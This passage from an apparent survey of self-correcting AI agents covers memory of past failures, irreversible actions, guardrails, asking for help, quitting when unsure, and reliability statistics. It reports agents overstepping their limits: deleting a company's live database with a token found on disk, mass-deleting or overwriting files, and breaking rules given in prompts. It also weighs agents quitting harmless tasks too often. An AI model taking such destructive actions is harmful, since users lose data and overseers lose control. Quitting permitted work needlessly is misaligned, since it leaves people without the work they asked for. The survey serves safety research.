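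| Full RetroAgent | 82.3% |

About half of RetroAgent's 15-point gain over ordinary training comes from discounting, which is unrelated to reflection. Adding lessons without the preference for rarely used ones seems to have hurt performance, though those results varied widely between runs. When the researchers removed the lessons at test time, the full version's first-attempt score fell from 82.3% to 77.1%, so most of the improvement was already in the model's weights.

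GPT-4o judged that 8.8% of the lessons from failures and 15.1% of those from successes contained invented content, so a model evidently can't always correctly explain why it succeeded. These rates fell to 3.8% and 11.9% when the model compared each attempt with one that had the opposite outcome.

### Matching the remedy to the kind of task

*Diagnosis Before Recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes DARC, a system that uses past failures to choose from a library of remedies people supplied in advance, without writing any new lessons. DARC finds the most common fault on a set of development tasks and keeps only the remedies that address it. It then tries short sequences of these remedies on training tasks, picks the sequence that best balances success and cost, and uses it unchanged in the test.

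In ALFWorld, the main fault was choosing actions that did not fit the situation, so the remedy ranks the possible actions and shows the model only the best 12. In AppWorld, where tasks involve several simulated apps, the remedy supplies missing procedures. For a set of financial data tasks, it provides examples of the exact format. The table compares the matching remedy with general advice and with a remedy meant for another fault.

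| Tasks | Matching remedy | General advice | Wrong remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 91.9% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| AppWorld | 70.2% | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| Financial data | 94.5% | 80.5% | 37.8% |

The results support limiting a remedy to the tasks it suits, but they provide less evidence about the diagnosis itself. On ALFWorld, searching the whole library without a diagnosis was just as accurate, so the diagnosis mainly saved search time. DARC tries its next remedy only after the benchmark's verifier reports a failure, and ALFWorld then restarts from the original state. A robot in a real kitchen usually has no such verifier and can't restart from the original state.

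### Robots that keep notes

*BUMBLE* (Shah, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gave a robot a memory of past mistakes for errands such as fetching a drink from another floor. A person flagged each bad decision, and a vision-language model wrote down why it was wrong. The team collected these notes before the test and did not update them afterwards. The closest comparison was COME, which had the same skills and short-term memory but no notes from earlier trials. BUMBLE completed eight more of the 70 trials than COME, but other features of the methods may account for some of that difference.

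*Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent practise on one version of each task. The agent stores the successful sequence of commands, replacing fixed positions with descriptions of objects. A shared memory adds general rules for success and known failures, such as closing the gripper on nothing. The comparison without memory removes both the stored sequences and the shared rules, so most of the gain could come from remembering what worked.

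*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test with SimplEvo. GPT-6 Astra controls a simulated robot directly and practises each task up to 15 times. After each attempt it can rewrite a text file of at most 32 kilobytes, discarding whatever no longer seems useful. The file covers the procedure, how to tell when the task is done and how to recover from errors. The file stays fixed during the test, and the comparison runs use the same scenes without it.

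| System and test | Success without the memory | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| BUMBLE, errands in three buildings | 35.7% (COME) | 47.1% |
| Harness VLA, objects moved | 31.0% | 87.0% |
| Harness VLA, instructions changed | 79.0% | 87.0% |
| SimplEvo, EBench | 67.4% | 85.3% |
| SimplEvo, RoboDojo | 40.8% | 66.1% |

On four high-precision tasks, SimplEvo's notes raised Astra's successes from 6 to 19 out of 40 when Astra controlled the arm directly, but only from 9 to 10 when a separate vision-language-action model moved it. In the second case, Astra could change its instructions to that model but not the movements that had failed.

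The notes also helped a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose success rate rose from 23.8% to 53.8%. They helped DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash less, partly because it often closed the gripper only to the object's width, without squeezing it. Astra almost always closed the gripper fully but had never written that down.

BUMBLE's notes cover only past mistakes, but its comparison is between two different methods. The Harness VLA and SimplEvo comparisons mix lessons about failure with other memories. *BrainMem* (2026) tests these lessons within a single system. Its planner for household-style tasks succeeded 64.0% of the time without memory and 76.0% with all its memory modules. Removing the stored reasons for failure lowered the score considerably, though removing the general insights lowered it more. RoboMemory, a 2025 framework that *Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites, also combines several memories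 modelled on the brain. *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (2026) provides 53 tasks for comparing such designs, in which agents first gather experience and later receive requests that depend on it.

### Failed experiments as memory

The comparisons above cover code, simulated tasks and robots, but not scientific research. When a recipe failed, A-Lab worked out which ingredients had reacted and used that to choose its next route, but only for the same target. A fair test of a library of failed experiments would give two copies of a research agent the same new problems and budget, and give only one access to the library.

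A memory of laboratory experiments should also record the conditions of each failure, because a reaction that gave no product with one batch of catalyst at 60 °C may work with another batch or at 80 °C. Inaccurate records can do harm, as when false readings of 180° steered Óptima's search away from promising mixtures.

### How "grip harder" spreads

In a hypothetical example, a robot takes a wet glass from a sink, and the glass slips. The camera doesn't detect the water, so the model records that the grip was too weak and that the robot should grip harder.

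The next three glasses are dry. The robot grips them harder and lifts them all, although its old grip would have worked too. If the harness scores lessons as RetroAgent does and moves $u$ a fifth of the way towards each result, the wrong lesson rises from 0.50 to 0.74. The score measures how often the robot succeeds when it uses the lesson, but what matters is the difference the lesson makes:

$$P(\text{success with the lesson}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

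For dry glasses, that difference is zero, but the lesson now looks reliable, so the harness shares it with other robots. A later summary shortens it to "grip firmly" without mentioning glass, and another robot crushes a paper cup.

Keeping the evidence with the lesson makes the error easier to find. A reviewer who can see the original images and force readings may notice drops on the glass, or at least that the glass came from the sink. SimplEvo stores commands and results alongside its lessons and prompts the model to treat the lessons as hypotheses to check against the current view. But it doesn't test new lessons before storing them, and Yao and colleagues leave such testing to future work.

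Until someone has tested the lesson more widely, the harness should also apply it only to glasses from the sink, with this gripper and up to a safe force. Changing the gripper pads should trigger a new test, since the old result may no longer hold.

The retest has to include the old method as well as the new one. ASPIRE stores a skill only after another agent has reproduced the success, but "grip harder" would pass that check on any dry glass. The robot should instead try the old grip and the firmer one on unbreakable glasses, both wet and dry. If wet glasses slip from both grips and dry ones don't, the harness should replace the lesson with an instruction to dry the glass first. If the firmer grip also holds wet glasses, the lesson is useful even though its explanation left out the water.

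## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Most of the methods described so far correct an error after it has happened, so they depend on being able to restore whatever the error changed. A robot that crushes a paper cup can take another one, but if it breaks a flask of solvent beside a hot plate, a lesson stored afterwards cannot undo the damage.

| | Software | Robots | Computational research | Laboratories |
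|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reverse an action? | Edits to a copy, yes; deleted live data, only from a backup | Moving an object, usually; breaking it, no | A failed run, yes; overwritten data, only from a backup | Rarely, because a reaction uses up its materials |
| How long can it pause? | Usually as long as it needs | Often under a second while moving | As long as it needs | Hours between experiments, perhaps seconds during one |
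| What does a retry cost? | Seconds or minutes of computing | Minutes, wear, and often a person to reset the scene | Minutes to weeks of computing | Fresh material and hours or days |
| Who or what could it harm? | Users and their data | People nearby, objects and the robot | Anyone who relies on a wrong result | Staff, equipment and scarce samples |
| Who should approve a risky action? | The owner of the live system | The person responsible for the site | The lead researcher, before publication | A scientist who knows the hazards |

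The last row describes sensible practice, not a strict rule. The main divide is between virtual and real environments. As Dong and colleagues point out, a program can reset a virtual environment, but restoring a real one takes physical action.

How easily a mistake can be undone can vary as much within a domain as between domains. A coding agent usually edits a branch, a separate copy of the code that nobody else uses until someone merges it. Deleting the branch undoes the edits. But the same agent may have access to customer records or an email account, and it can't unsend an email. A research agent can rerun a simulation, but once it has tuned its method on the final test data, those data no longer provide an independent test.

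The same action may be reversible by one route and not by another. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on the blog of Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website. Deletions through Railway's programming interface, which the agent had used with an access token it found on disk, took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that customers now have 48 hours to undo a deletion made by either route.

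### How a rename destroyed 883 files

*Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes a loss that could not be undone. A user had asked Cursor's agent to rename several hundred photographs, changing the first part of each name and keeping the number at the end. The agent wrote a short script that matched each old name against a pattern and built the new name from the matching parts.

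The script relied on a feature of bash, a program that runs typed commands. The user's Mac ran a similar program, zsh, which left the variable meant to hold the matching parts empty. Every photograph therefore got the same new name, and each one replaced the one before, leaving one file out of about 883. The user looked for backups and found no local snapshots. A reply on the forum suggested recovery software, with medium odds of success.

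The agent did not count the files or check that the new names were all different. Counting the files afterwards would only have revealed the loss, whereas comparing the new names before running the script would have prevented it. The forum reply recommends doing this with a dry run, in which the script prints its commands without carrying them out.

AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes a similar loss. The agent failed to create a folder but carried on as if it existed, and its attempts to move files there overwrote all but one of them. In both cases the damage came from moving or renaming files, which is normally easy to reverse. A harness that required approval only for deletions would have missed both.

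### When a retry is a bad bet

Suppose an agent's first attempt has failed, and a retry has probability $p$ of succeeding. Success is worth $B$, and another failure costs $C$. The expected value of the retry is

$$V = pB - (1-p)\,C$$

Suppose a retry has an 80% chance of success, and a success saves \$10 of a person's work. If a failed retry in code costs \$1 of computing, the retry is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 1$, or \$7.80 on average. If a failed retry on a robot costs \$100 because the arm may damage a part, the value is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100$, an average loss of \$12.

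The retry breaks even when $p = C/(B+C)$, which is about 9% for the code and 91% for the robot. It therefore makes sense for a harness to retry by default on a branch, but the same policy would lose money on the robot even though the model is equally likely to succeed.

A check before the action can change the result. Suppose a simulation blocks 90% of the robot's bad attempts, and also 10% of its good ones. The retry is now worth

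$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 10 \;-\; 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 100 = 5.20$$

dollars, minus the cost of the simulation. If a failure cost \$1,000 instead of \$100, the same check would leave an expected loss of \$12.80. A check that is good enough to protect a cheap part may be far too weak to protect an expensive one, let alone a person.

### Sandboxes, delays and staged release

The usual protection for code is a sandbox, an environment in which an agent can run programs without affecting anything outside. The agent works on a copy of the code with test data, and only its finished patch leaves the sandbox. In a staged release, the team then gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users and watches for errors before giving it to more. If the new version corrupts users' records, only that 1% are affected. But if each stage lasts a day, a staged release won't catch a fault that takes a month to appear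 before everyone has the new version.

A sandbox protects live data only if the agent cannot reach the data. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found a working token. Alexey Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services, also lost a live database to an agent. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he wanted to save money by running a new project on the same private network as an existing one, and calls this the first mistake.

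A delay like Railway's can make a deletion reversible, but only if someone notices the loss within 48 hours and the agent can't cancel the delay.

### Rules that the model cannot override

A guardrail is a separate component that blocks any action that breaks a fixed rule. A harness can also put the rule in the model's prompt, but the model may not follow it. According to the forum reply about the lost photographs, Cursor's Plan mode restricted shell commands only through the prompt.

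Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, compared the two approaches on robots. With Safety Chip, a person writes rules in English, a language model translates them into a formal notation called linear temporal logic, and an expert checks the translation. For instance, one rule required the robot to turn on a coffee machine before picking up a book:

$$\neg\,\text{grabbed(book)} \;\;\mathsf{W}\;\; \text{switched on(coffee machine)}$$

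The symbol $\neg$ means "not", and $\mathsf{W}$ means that the first condition must hold unless and until the second becomes true. Software converts the rules into a map of permitted states and tests each proposed action against it before the robot moves. If an action would break a rule, the software blocks it, a language model explains why, and the agent chooses again. The software can also stop the agent from finishing too early. In one run, the agent delivered a book and tried to end the task, but a rule required it to deliver some mail as well.

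The researchers tested GPT-4 on simulated household tasks with one to five rules, and on two tasks with up to ten rules using Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm.

| | Simulation: task completed | Simulation: no rule broken | Spot: task completed | Spot: no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 94% | 30% | not tested | not tested |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 98% | 34% |
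| Safety Chip, unchecked translation | 88% | 94% | not tested | not tested |
| Safety Chip, checked translation | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

When the agent controlling the Spot robot had more than five rules in its prompt, it broke at least one in every run. It still completed nearly every task, so measuring only completion would not have revealed the violations. In three further tests where the rules made the task impossible, Safety Chip stopped the agent, while the agent with rules in its prompt went ahead and broke them.

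The perfect scores follow largely from the design. Safety Chip blocked actions using the same formal rules that determined whether a run counted as safe. The simulator supplied the true positions of objects, and the researchers assumed that Spot would have no mechanical failures. Blocking unsafe actions hardly reduced the number of completed tasks, which is more informative than the perfect scores. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones probably follow long lists of rules better, but a prompt can't guarantee that they will.

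A guardrail can fail because a rule is wrong. When no expert checked the translations, some were wrong, and the agent completed fewer tasks. A missing rule is more dangerous. A rule against deleting files would have let the agent rename all 883 photographs, because the script contained no delete command. A rule can also fail because of poor perception, as when the camera misses a glass flask and a rule about flasks has no effect.

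Some rules are easier to get right, such as the limits on command values in PUDA, the laboratory harness by Ren and colleagues. PUDA can also require approval for riskier actions.

### Preparing an escape before the alarm

Blocking an action is enough only when it is safe to do nothing. A drone in the air has to go somewhere, so it needs a safe alternative as well as a rule that blocks unsafe actions. AESOP, the earlier drone system, kept a landing area within reach while a slow model decided whether an anomaly was dangerous. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha et al., 2025) describes FORTRESS, which also finds its own landing places and plans a route around hazards.

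The system does the slow work during normal flight. A vision-language model marks possible landing places, such as empty flat roofs, in about six seconds. Another model takes 4 to 16 seconds to list possible dangers, such as high temperatures or people nearby.

To recognise these dangers quickly, FORTRESS uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It describes what is near a location, and measures the distance between that description $\omega$ and each danger $\phi$:

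$$d(\omega,\phi) = 1 - \cos(e_\omega, e_\phi)$$

Here $e_\omega$ and $e_\phi$ are the two lists of numbers. The location counts as unsafe if the distance is below a threshold. FORTRESS sets the threshold so that only a small share of descriptions from known safe situations fall below it. A person and a ladder are both ordinary on a building site, but "person on a ladder" is close to "worker injury", so the robot keeps away. After an alarm, this comparison takes about 0.01 seconds, and planning the route takes another 1.3 seconds on average.

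The best version of FORTRESS recognised 82% of unsafe descriptions and accepted 98% of safe ones on data from a walking robot in a room under construction. The version that used OpenAI's embedding model recognised only 51% of unsafe descriptions. The best embedding model was different in each of three tests, and the one that did best on the data from this room did worst on invented descriptions for boats. A team would therefore have to test the models where the robot will work.

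OpenAI's o4-mini, a slower reasoning model, recognised every unsafe description but rejected 30% of the safe ones. Ganai and colleagues rank the methods by the average of the two rates, which puts FORTRESS first. But the two errors are rarely equally serious, since a drone that rejects a safe roof can often use another, while one that lands on a burning roof is lost. If o4-mini could answer in time, it might be the better choice for a landing.

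FORTRESS needs people to describe the general kinds of fallback, such as landing on a roof. It also keeps a fixed distance from each hazard and does not yet handle moving obstacles.

### Asking for help at the right moment

Unclear instructions can be dangerous. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for determining when the robot should ask.

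In KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the harness adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then scores each option, and KnowNo keeps those that score above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. People first mark the right option in $N$ example situations. If the target success rate is $1-\epsilon$, KnowNo sets the threshold so that the right option passes in at least

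$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

of them. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, that is 341. In practice, KnowNo is slightly stricter, in case the examples are unrepresentative by chance. If new situations come from the same mix as the examples, the right option should remain at least 85% of the time. This holds even if the model's scores are poor, because the threshold then drops, more options remain and the robot asks more often.

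The researchers tested KnowNo on two physical robots. One handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, and the other sorted toy food, with a target of 75%. The comparison method adds options in order of score until their total reaches a set level.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
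| Kitchen, comparison method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting, comparison method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan and asked for help less often than the comparison method. But in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out the right plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plans, that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and that the person gives the right answer.

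The sorting robot asked for help in 92% of trials, which leaves little point in automating the task. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so the robot would presumably ask less often if they were clearer.

The target is also an average over all situations, so the 15% of plans that are wrong could include putting a metal bowl in the microwave as well as putting an apple in the wrong drawer. A team that wants to rule out a particular accident needs a guardrail against it.

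### Quitting when unsure

A simpler method is to let the agent stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), using 12 models and 144 tasks in which the user's instructions left out something important. In one task, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and the agent might let in the wrong person. A language model simulated the tools, so the agents could do no real harm.

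The agents worked under three prompts. The first did not mention quitting, the second allowed it, and the third required it whenever the agent could not rule out harm or needed more information. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Compared with the first prompt, allowing agents to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17. Requiring them to quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The table compares the first and third prompts for four of the models.

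| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks the agent quit when required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell slightly on average, with a loss of about 0.10 for the six proprietary models and a gain of about 0.04 for the six open ones. Safety rose by 0.64 for the proprietary models and by about 0.15 for the open ones. Llama 3.1 8B did not quit any task under the prompt that required quitting. The usual weakness of a rule in a prompt is that the model may not follow it.

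These results probably understate how much helpfulness agents lose by being cautious. Most of the models were not very helpful on these tasks to begin with, so they lost little by quitting. Every task also contained a risk, so the experiment can't measure how often an agent would quit ordinary, harmless tasks, and an agent that quit 72% of those too would be of little use.

Quitting helps only if the agent can stop safely. A robot holding a pan of hot oil has to put it down before quitting, and an agent that quits halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The harness should either give the agent a safe way to stop or have it decide whether to go ahead before it starts.

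Quitting and asking for help both work only if the agent has some sign that it is unsure. The agent that renamed the photographs had a clear instruction and a script that looked correct, so it might well have gone ahead under either method.

### What a person should approve

A person can catch some of an agent's confident mistakes, but Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action creates friction without necessarily making agents safer, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic sells such agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the argument is plausible because someone who has just approved dozens of harmless commands may not read the next one carefully.

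The harness should require approval before an action only when it can't undo that action. Watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong is no substitute for this approval. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Thousands of files would have been gone by the time a person had noticed and stopped it.

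The request should also show what the action will do. The forum reply about the photographs advises users to review any script that renames files in bulk. But to find the fault in that script, the user would have needed to know how bash and zsh differ. A list of the old and new names would have shown the same new name on all 883 lines.

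## How many trials show that an agent is reliable

A team needs to know how often an agent fails before letting it act without a person's approval. A handful of trials without a failure is only weak evidence that the agent rarely fails.

Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials. It then has a probability of $(1-p)^n$ of succeeding every time. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

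$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For longer records, $3/n$ is a good approximation. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses a version of this bound that also covers records with failures. Under that version, a team that sees one failure needs 473 trials in total, instead of 299, to show a failure rate below 1%.

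Even a 1% failure rate may be too high for an agent in constant use, since it gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 uses. The bound also holds only if the agent works under the same conditions as in the test, so thirty perfect grasps of dry glasses don't show how reliably it can grasp wet ones.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which an agent fails every test of a dangerous task. In one example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails each one ten times from a prepared starting point. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, these results support the claim that the risk of it completing the task is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support that claim for only 10 attempts. Checkpoints preserve progress in this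 way, so a team that adds them needs more evidence to rule out a dangerous result.

### Many runs, few tasks

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues on stopping rules, the challenge tests accepted 709 programs, none of them wrong. These programs were repeated attempts at only 30 functions, and if the tests miss a fault in one attempt at a function, they may well miss it in the next. For new functions, it is therefore safer to use the bound for 30 trials, 9.5%, than the 0.4% that 709 independent trials would give.

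Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. If an agent attempts each of $M$ tasks $N$ times, the variance of its average success rate is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{NM}$$

Here $\rho$ is the agent's chance of success on a task, and $\tau^2$ measures how much that chance varies between tasks. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48%, with a margin of about 14 percentage points. Treating all 400 runs as independent tasks would have given a margin of 5 points.

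Repeated runs are the right evidence when the agent will do only one job, such as packing the same reels all day. Even then, robot trials may not be independent. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that they can share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. For example, a camera that is slightly out of place throughout a session affects every grasp in it.

### Succeeding once or every time

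If an agent has a probability $p$ of success on each of $k$ independent attempts, then

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds in 95% of attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in twenty attempts, but has only a 36% chance of succeeding in all twenty. Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts.

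The chance of at least one success in several attempts is a suitable measure for a coding agent that works on a separate copy of the code, because the harness can discard failed patches. This measure assumes that a verifier can pick out the correct patch, and a weak verifier has more chances to accept a wrong one as the number of attempts grows. For a robot in use or a coding agent that can change live data, the chance of succeeding on every attempt matters more, because a later success does not undo the damage from an earlier failure.

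In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, since with a 66.5% chance of success on every task it would have solved only about 0.03% of them all 20 times.

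Two agents with similar average success rates can differ greatly in how consistently they succeed on the same task. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Kimi K3 succeeded in 29% of attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 28%. Gemini succeeded in all eight attempts on 18% of tasks, while Kimi did so on almost none. Simply retrying would probably help Kimi more, because its failures are less tied to particular tasks.

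The choice of measure can also hide an improvement. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.8-27B's success per attempt on the business tasks from 51.7% to 60.8%. But Milletarì and Kundu found no significant difference between the original and trained versions in the chance of at least one success in five or twenty attempts. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

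### What teams can afford to test

The business benchmark required 10,140 runs per model, which is practical because software can reset each task and run many copies at once. Even so, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that researchers too often base an agent's score on a single run.

Robot experiments are much smaller. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, found 89 papers that reported real-robot experiments, and 19 of them did not give the number of trials. Among papers that gave a number per task or condition, the most common was 10. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, found similar numbers in 13 papers on vision-language-action models (VLAs), none of which reported confidence intervals.

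With ten trials and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026). A hundred trials reduce it to about 10 points. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each robot policy, according to the calculation in *Physical AI*.

Researchers can compare two policies with fewer trials by starting both from the same positions and comparing the outcomes in pairs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference, assuming that the two policies get different results in 30% of pairs. Its full protocol, which nobody has run yet, also tests unfamiliar objects and would need 942 trials to compare two policies on three tasks. At one minute per trial, that would take about 16 hours, not counting repairs and scoring.

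Some studies come closer to these numbers. *RaC* (2025), which trains robots to recover from mistakes, used 60 trials per policy and reported confidence intervals. At a success rate near 50%, 60 trials give a margin of error of about 12 points.

Recording more than success or failure can also reduce the number of trials needed. Arkhangelskiy compared how long robots took to place each object, and could distinguish some policies with 25 to 30 trials per object. A test of success alone would need 600 to 1,500 pairs per object to detect a five-point difference in success rate. But the timing test can detect a difference in speed between two equally reliable robots, so it can't replace counting failures.

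### When simulated trials can stand in for real ones

Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of robot trials, but a simulator that correctly shows which policy is best can still give the wrong failure rate for it. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared the rankings of five vision-language-action models (VLAs) in three simulators with their rankings on real robots. A score of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

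| What changed in the test | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and image quality | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Positions of objects | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Wording of instructions | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.50 | not tested | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

These scores are uncertain because the researchers ran only five real trials for each combination of policy, task and change, and because five policies in random order would score 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Briefly training the policies in REALM raised its average score to 0.88.

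Simulator developers often report closer agreement. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates, but on only three tasks. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general handling tasks and 0.74 for all tasks. The policy did worse on precision tasks in simulation, where it could not make up for errors by trying again.

A simulator whose results correlate highly with real ones can still give the wrong failure rate. If it overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, it still ranks the policies perfectly. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones on the same task. A simulator's rules can also cause such a gap. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), robots turned a mug upright more often in reality than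 in simulation. When the researchers cut off the real trials at the simulator's time limit, the success rate fell to a similarly low level.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct the simulator's estimate:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average simulated result} + \text{average of (real} - \text{simulated) in paired trials}$$

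Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. The team then runs 50 scenes both in simulation and in reality, and the robot succeeds in 39 of the simulated scenes and 30 of the real ones. The simulator is 18 points too optimistic in those scenes, so the corrected estimate is 62%. In experiments, this method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%. It gives no reduction if the simulator can't predict which scenes will go wrong. Because a simulator can be too optimistic, a perfect record in 299 simulated trials doesn't show that a real robot fails less than 1% of the time.

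### Repeating an experiment somewhere else

A laboratory may be able to run an experiment only once, especially if it uses up a scarce sample. If repeats are possible, it also matters where they are done. Replication by another laboratory changes the instruments, reagents and people, so it tests for errors that repeats in one laboratory would share.

The formula for runs and tasks also applies to repeats and laboratories. Suppose results typically differ by 3% between laboratories and by 2% between repeats in the same one. The average of ten repeats in one laboratory has a standard error of 3.1%. Two repeats in each of five laboratories reduce it to 1.5% with the same number of experiments.

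Replication can still preserve a mistake in the analysis. If another laboratory had repeated A-Lab's syntheses and used the same automated analysis, it might have misidentified the same compounds. The second laboratory should therefore analyse the raw data independently. When an experiment can't be repeated, others can at least check the measurement using saved data and leftover material.

### A fair test of self-correction

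A fair test of a correction loop compares it with a baseline that has the same model, tools, first prompt and budget. After a failure, the agent in the loop receives criticism and revises its work, while the baseline agent starts again from scratch. The budget should cover writing the criticism and running the tests.

For a robot, the budget should also cover time and physical attempts. Both versions have to continue from where the failed attempt left the objects, unless a person resets the scene for both.

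The harness must not use the correct answer to decide when to stop. Doing so would protect right answers from bad revisions, which made self-correction look helpful in the early experiments that Huang and colleagues repeated. The test should use the answer key or hidden tests only to grade the final results.

It should also count harms separately from repairs. If $d$ is the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results, and $s$ is the share of those that the correction loop wins, its net gain is

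$$(2s-1)\,d$$

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses this formula to decide whether to accept a change to an agent, and calculates a lower bound on the gain. Suppose that on 200 tasks, the correction loop solves 18 that the retry misses and misses 6 that the retry solves, for a net gain of 12 tasks, or 6 percentage points. Another loop might solve 40 that the retry misses and miss 28 that the retry solves, which is also a net gain of 12. If correction and retrying were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 40 to 28 about 18% of the time. The second loop's gain is less certain, and it also fails on more tasks that a plain retry would have solved.

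Running each task once can't show whether the agent has become less dependable on it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) ran 17 programming tasks five times each and counted the tasks that succeeded less often than with a single-pass baseline and those that no longer succeeded at all. For robots and laboratories, the count should also include broken equipment, spoiled samples and times when a person had to step in.

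Robot tests need further precautions because conditions change during the day. Arkhangelskiy recommends testing the policies in random order within the same session, without letting the operator know which one is running. The team should fix the number of trials in advance or use a statistical test designed for early stopping. Stopping whenever the correction loop happens to be ahead will overestimate its benefit.

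An agent can also appear reliable if it abandons difficult tasks and those runs are left out of the total. The laboratory benchmark that Zhang and colleagues propose counts abandoned runs and records human interventions. Kamoi and colleagues require tests with strong correction prompts before anyone concludes that self-correction does not work, and they recommend giving the agent any outside tools it would have in real use.
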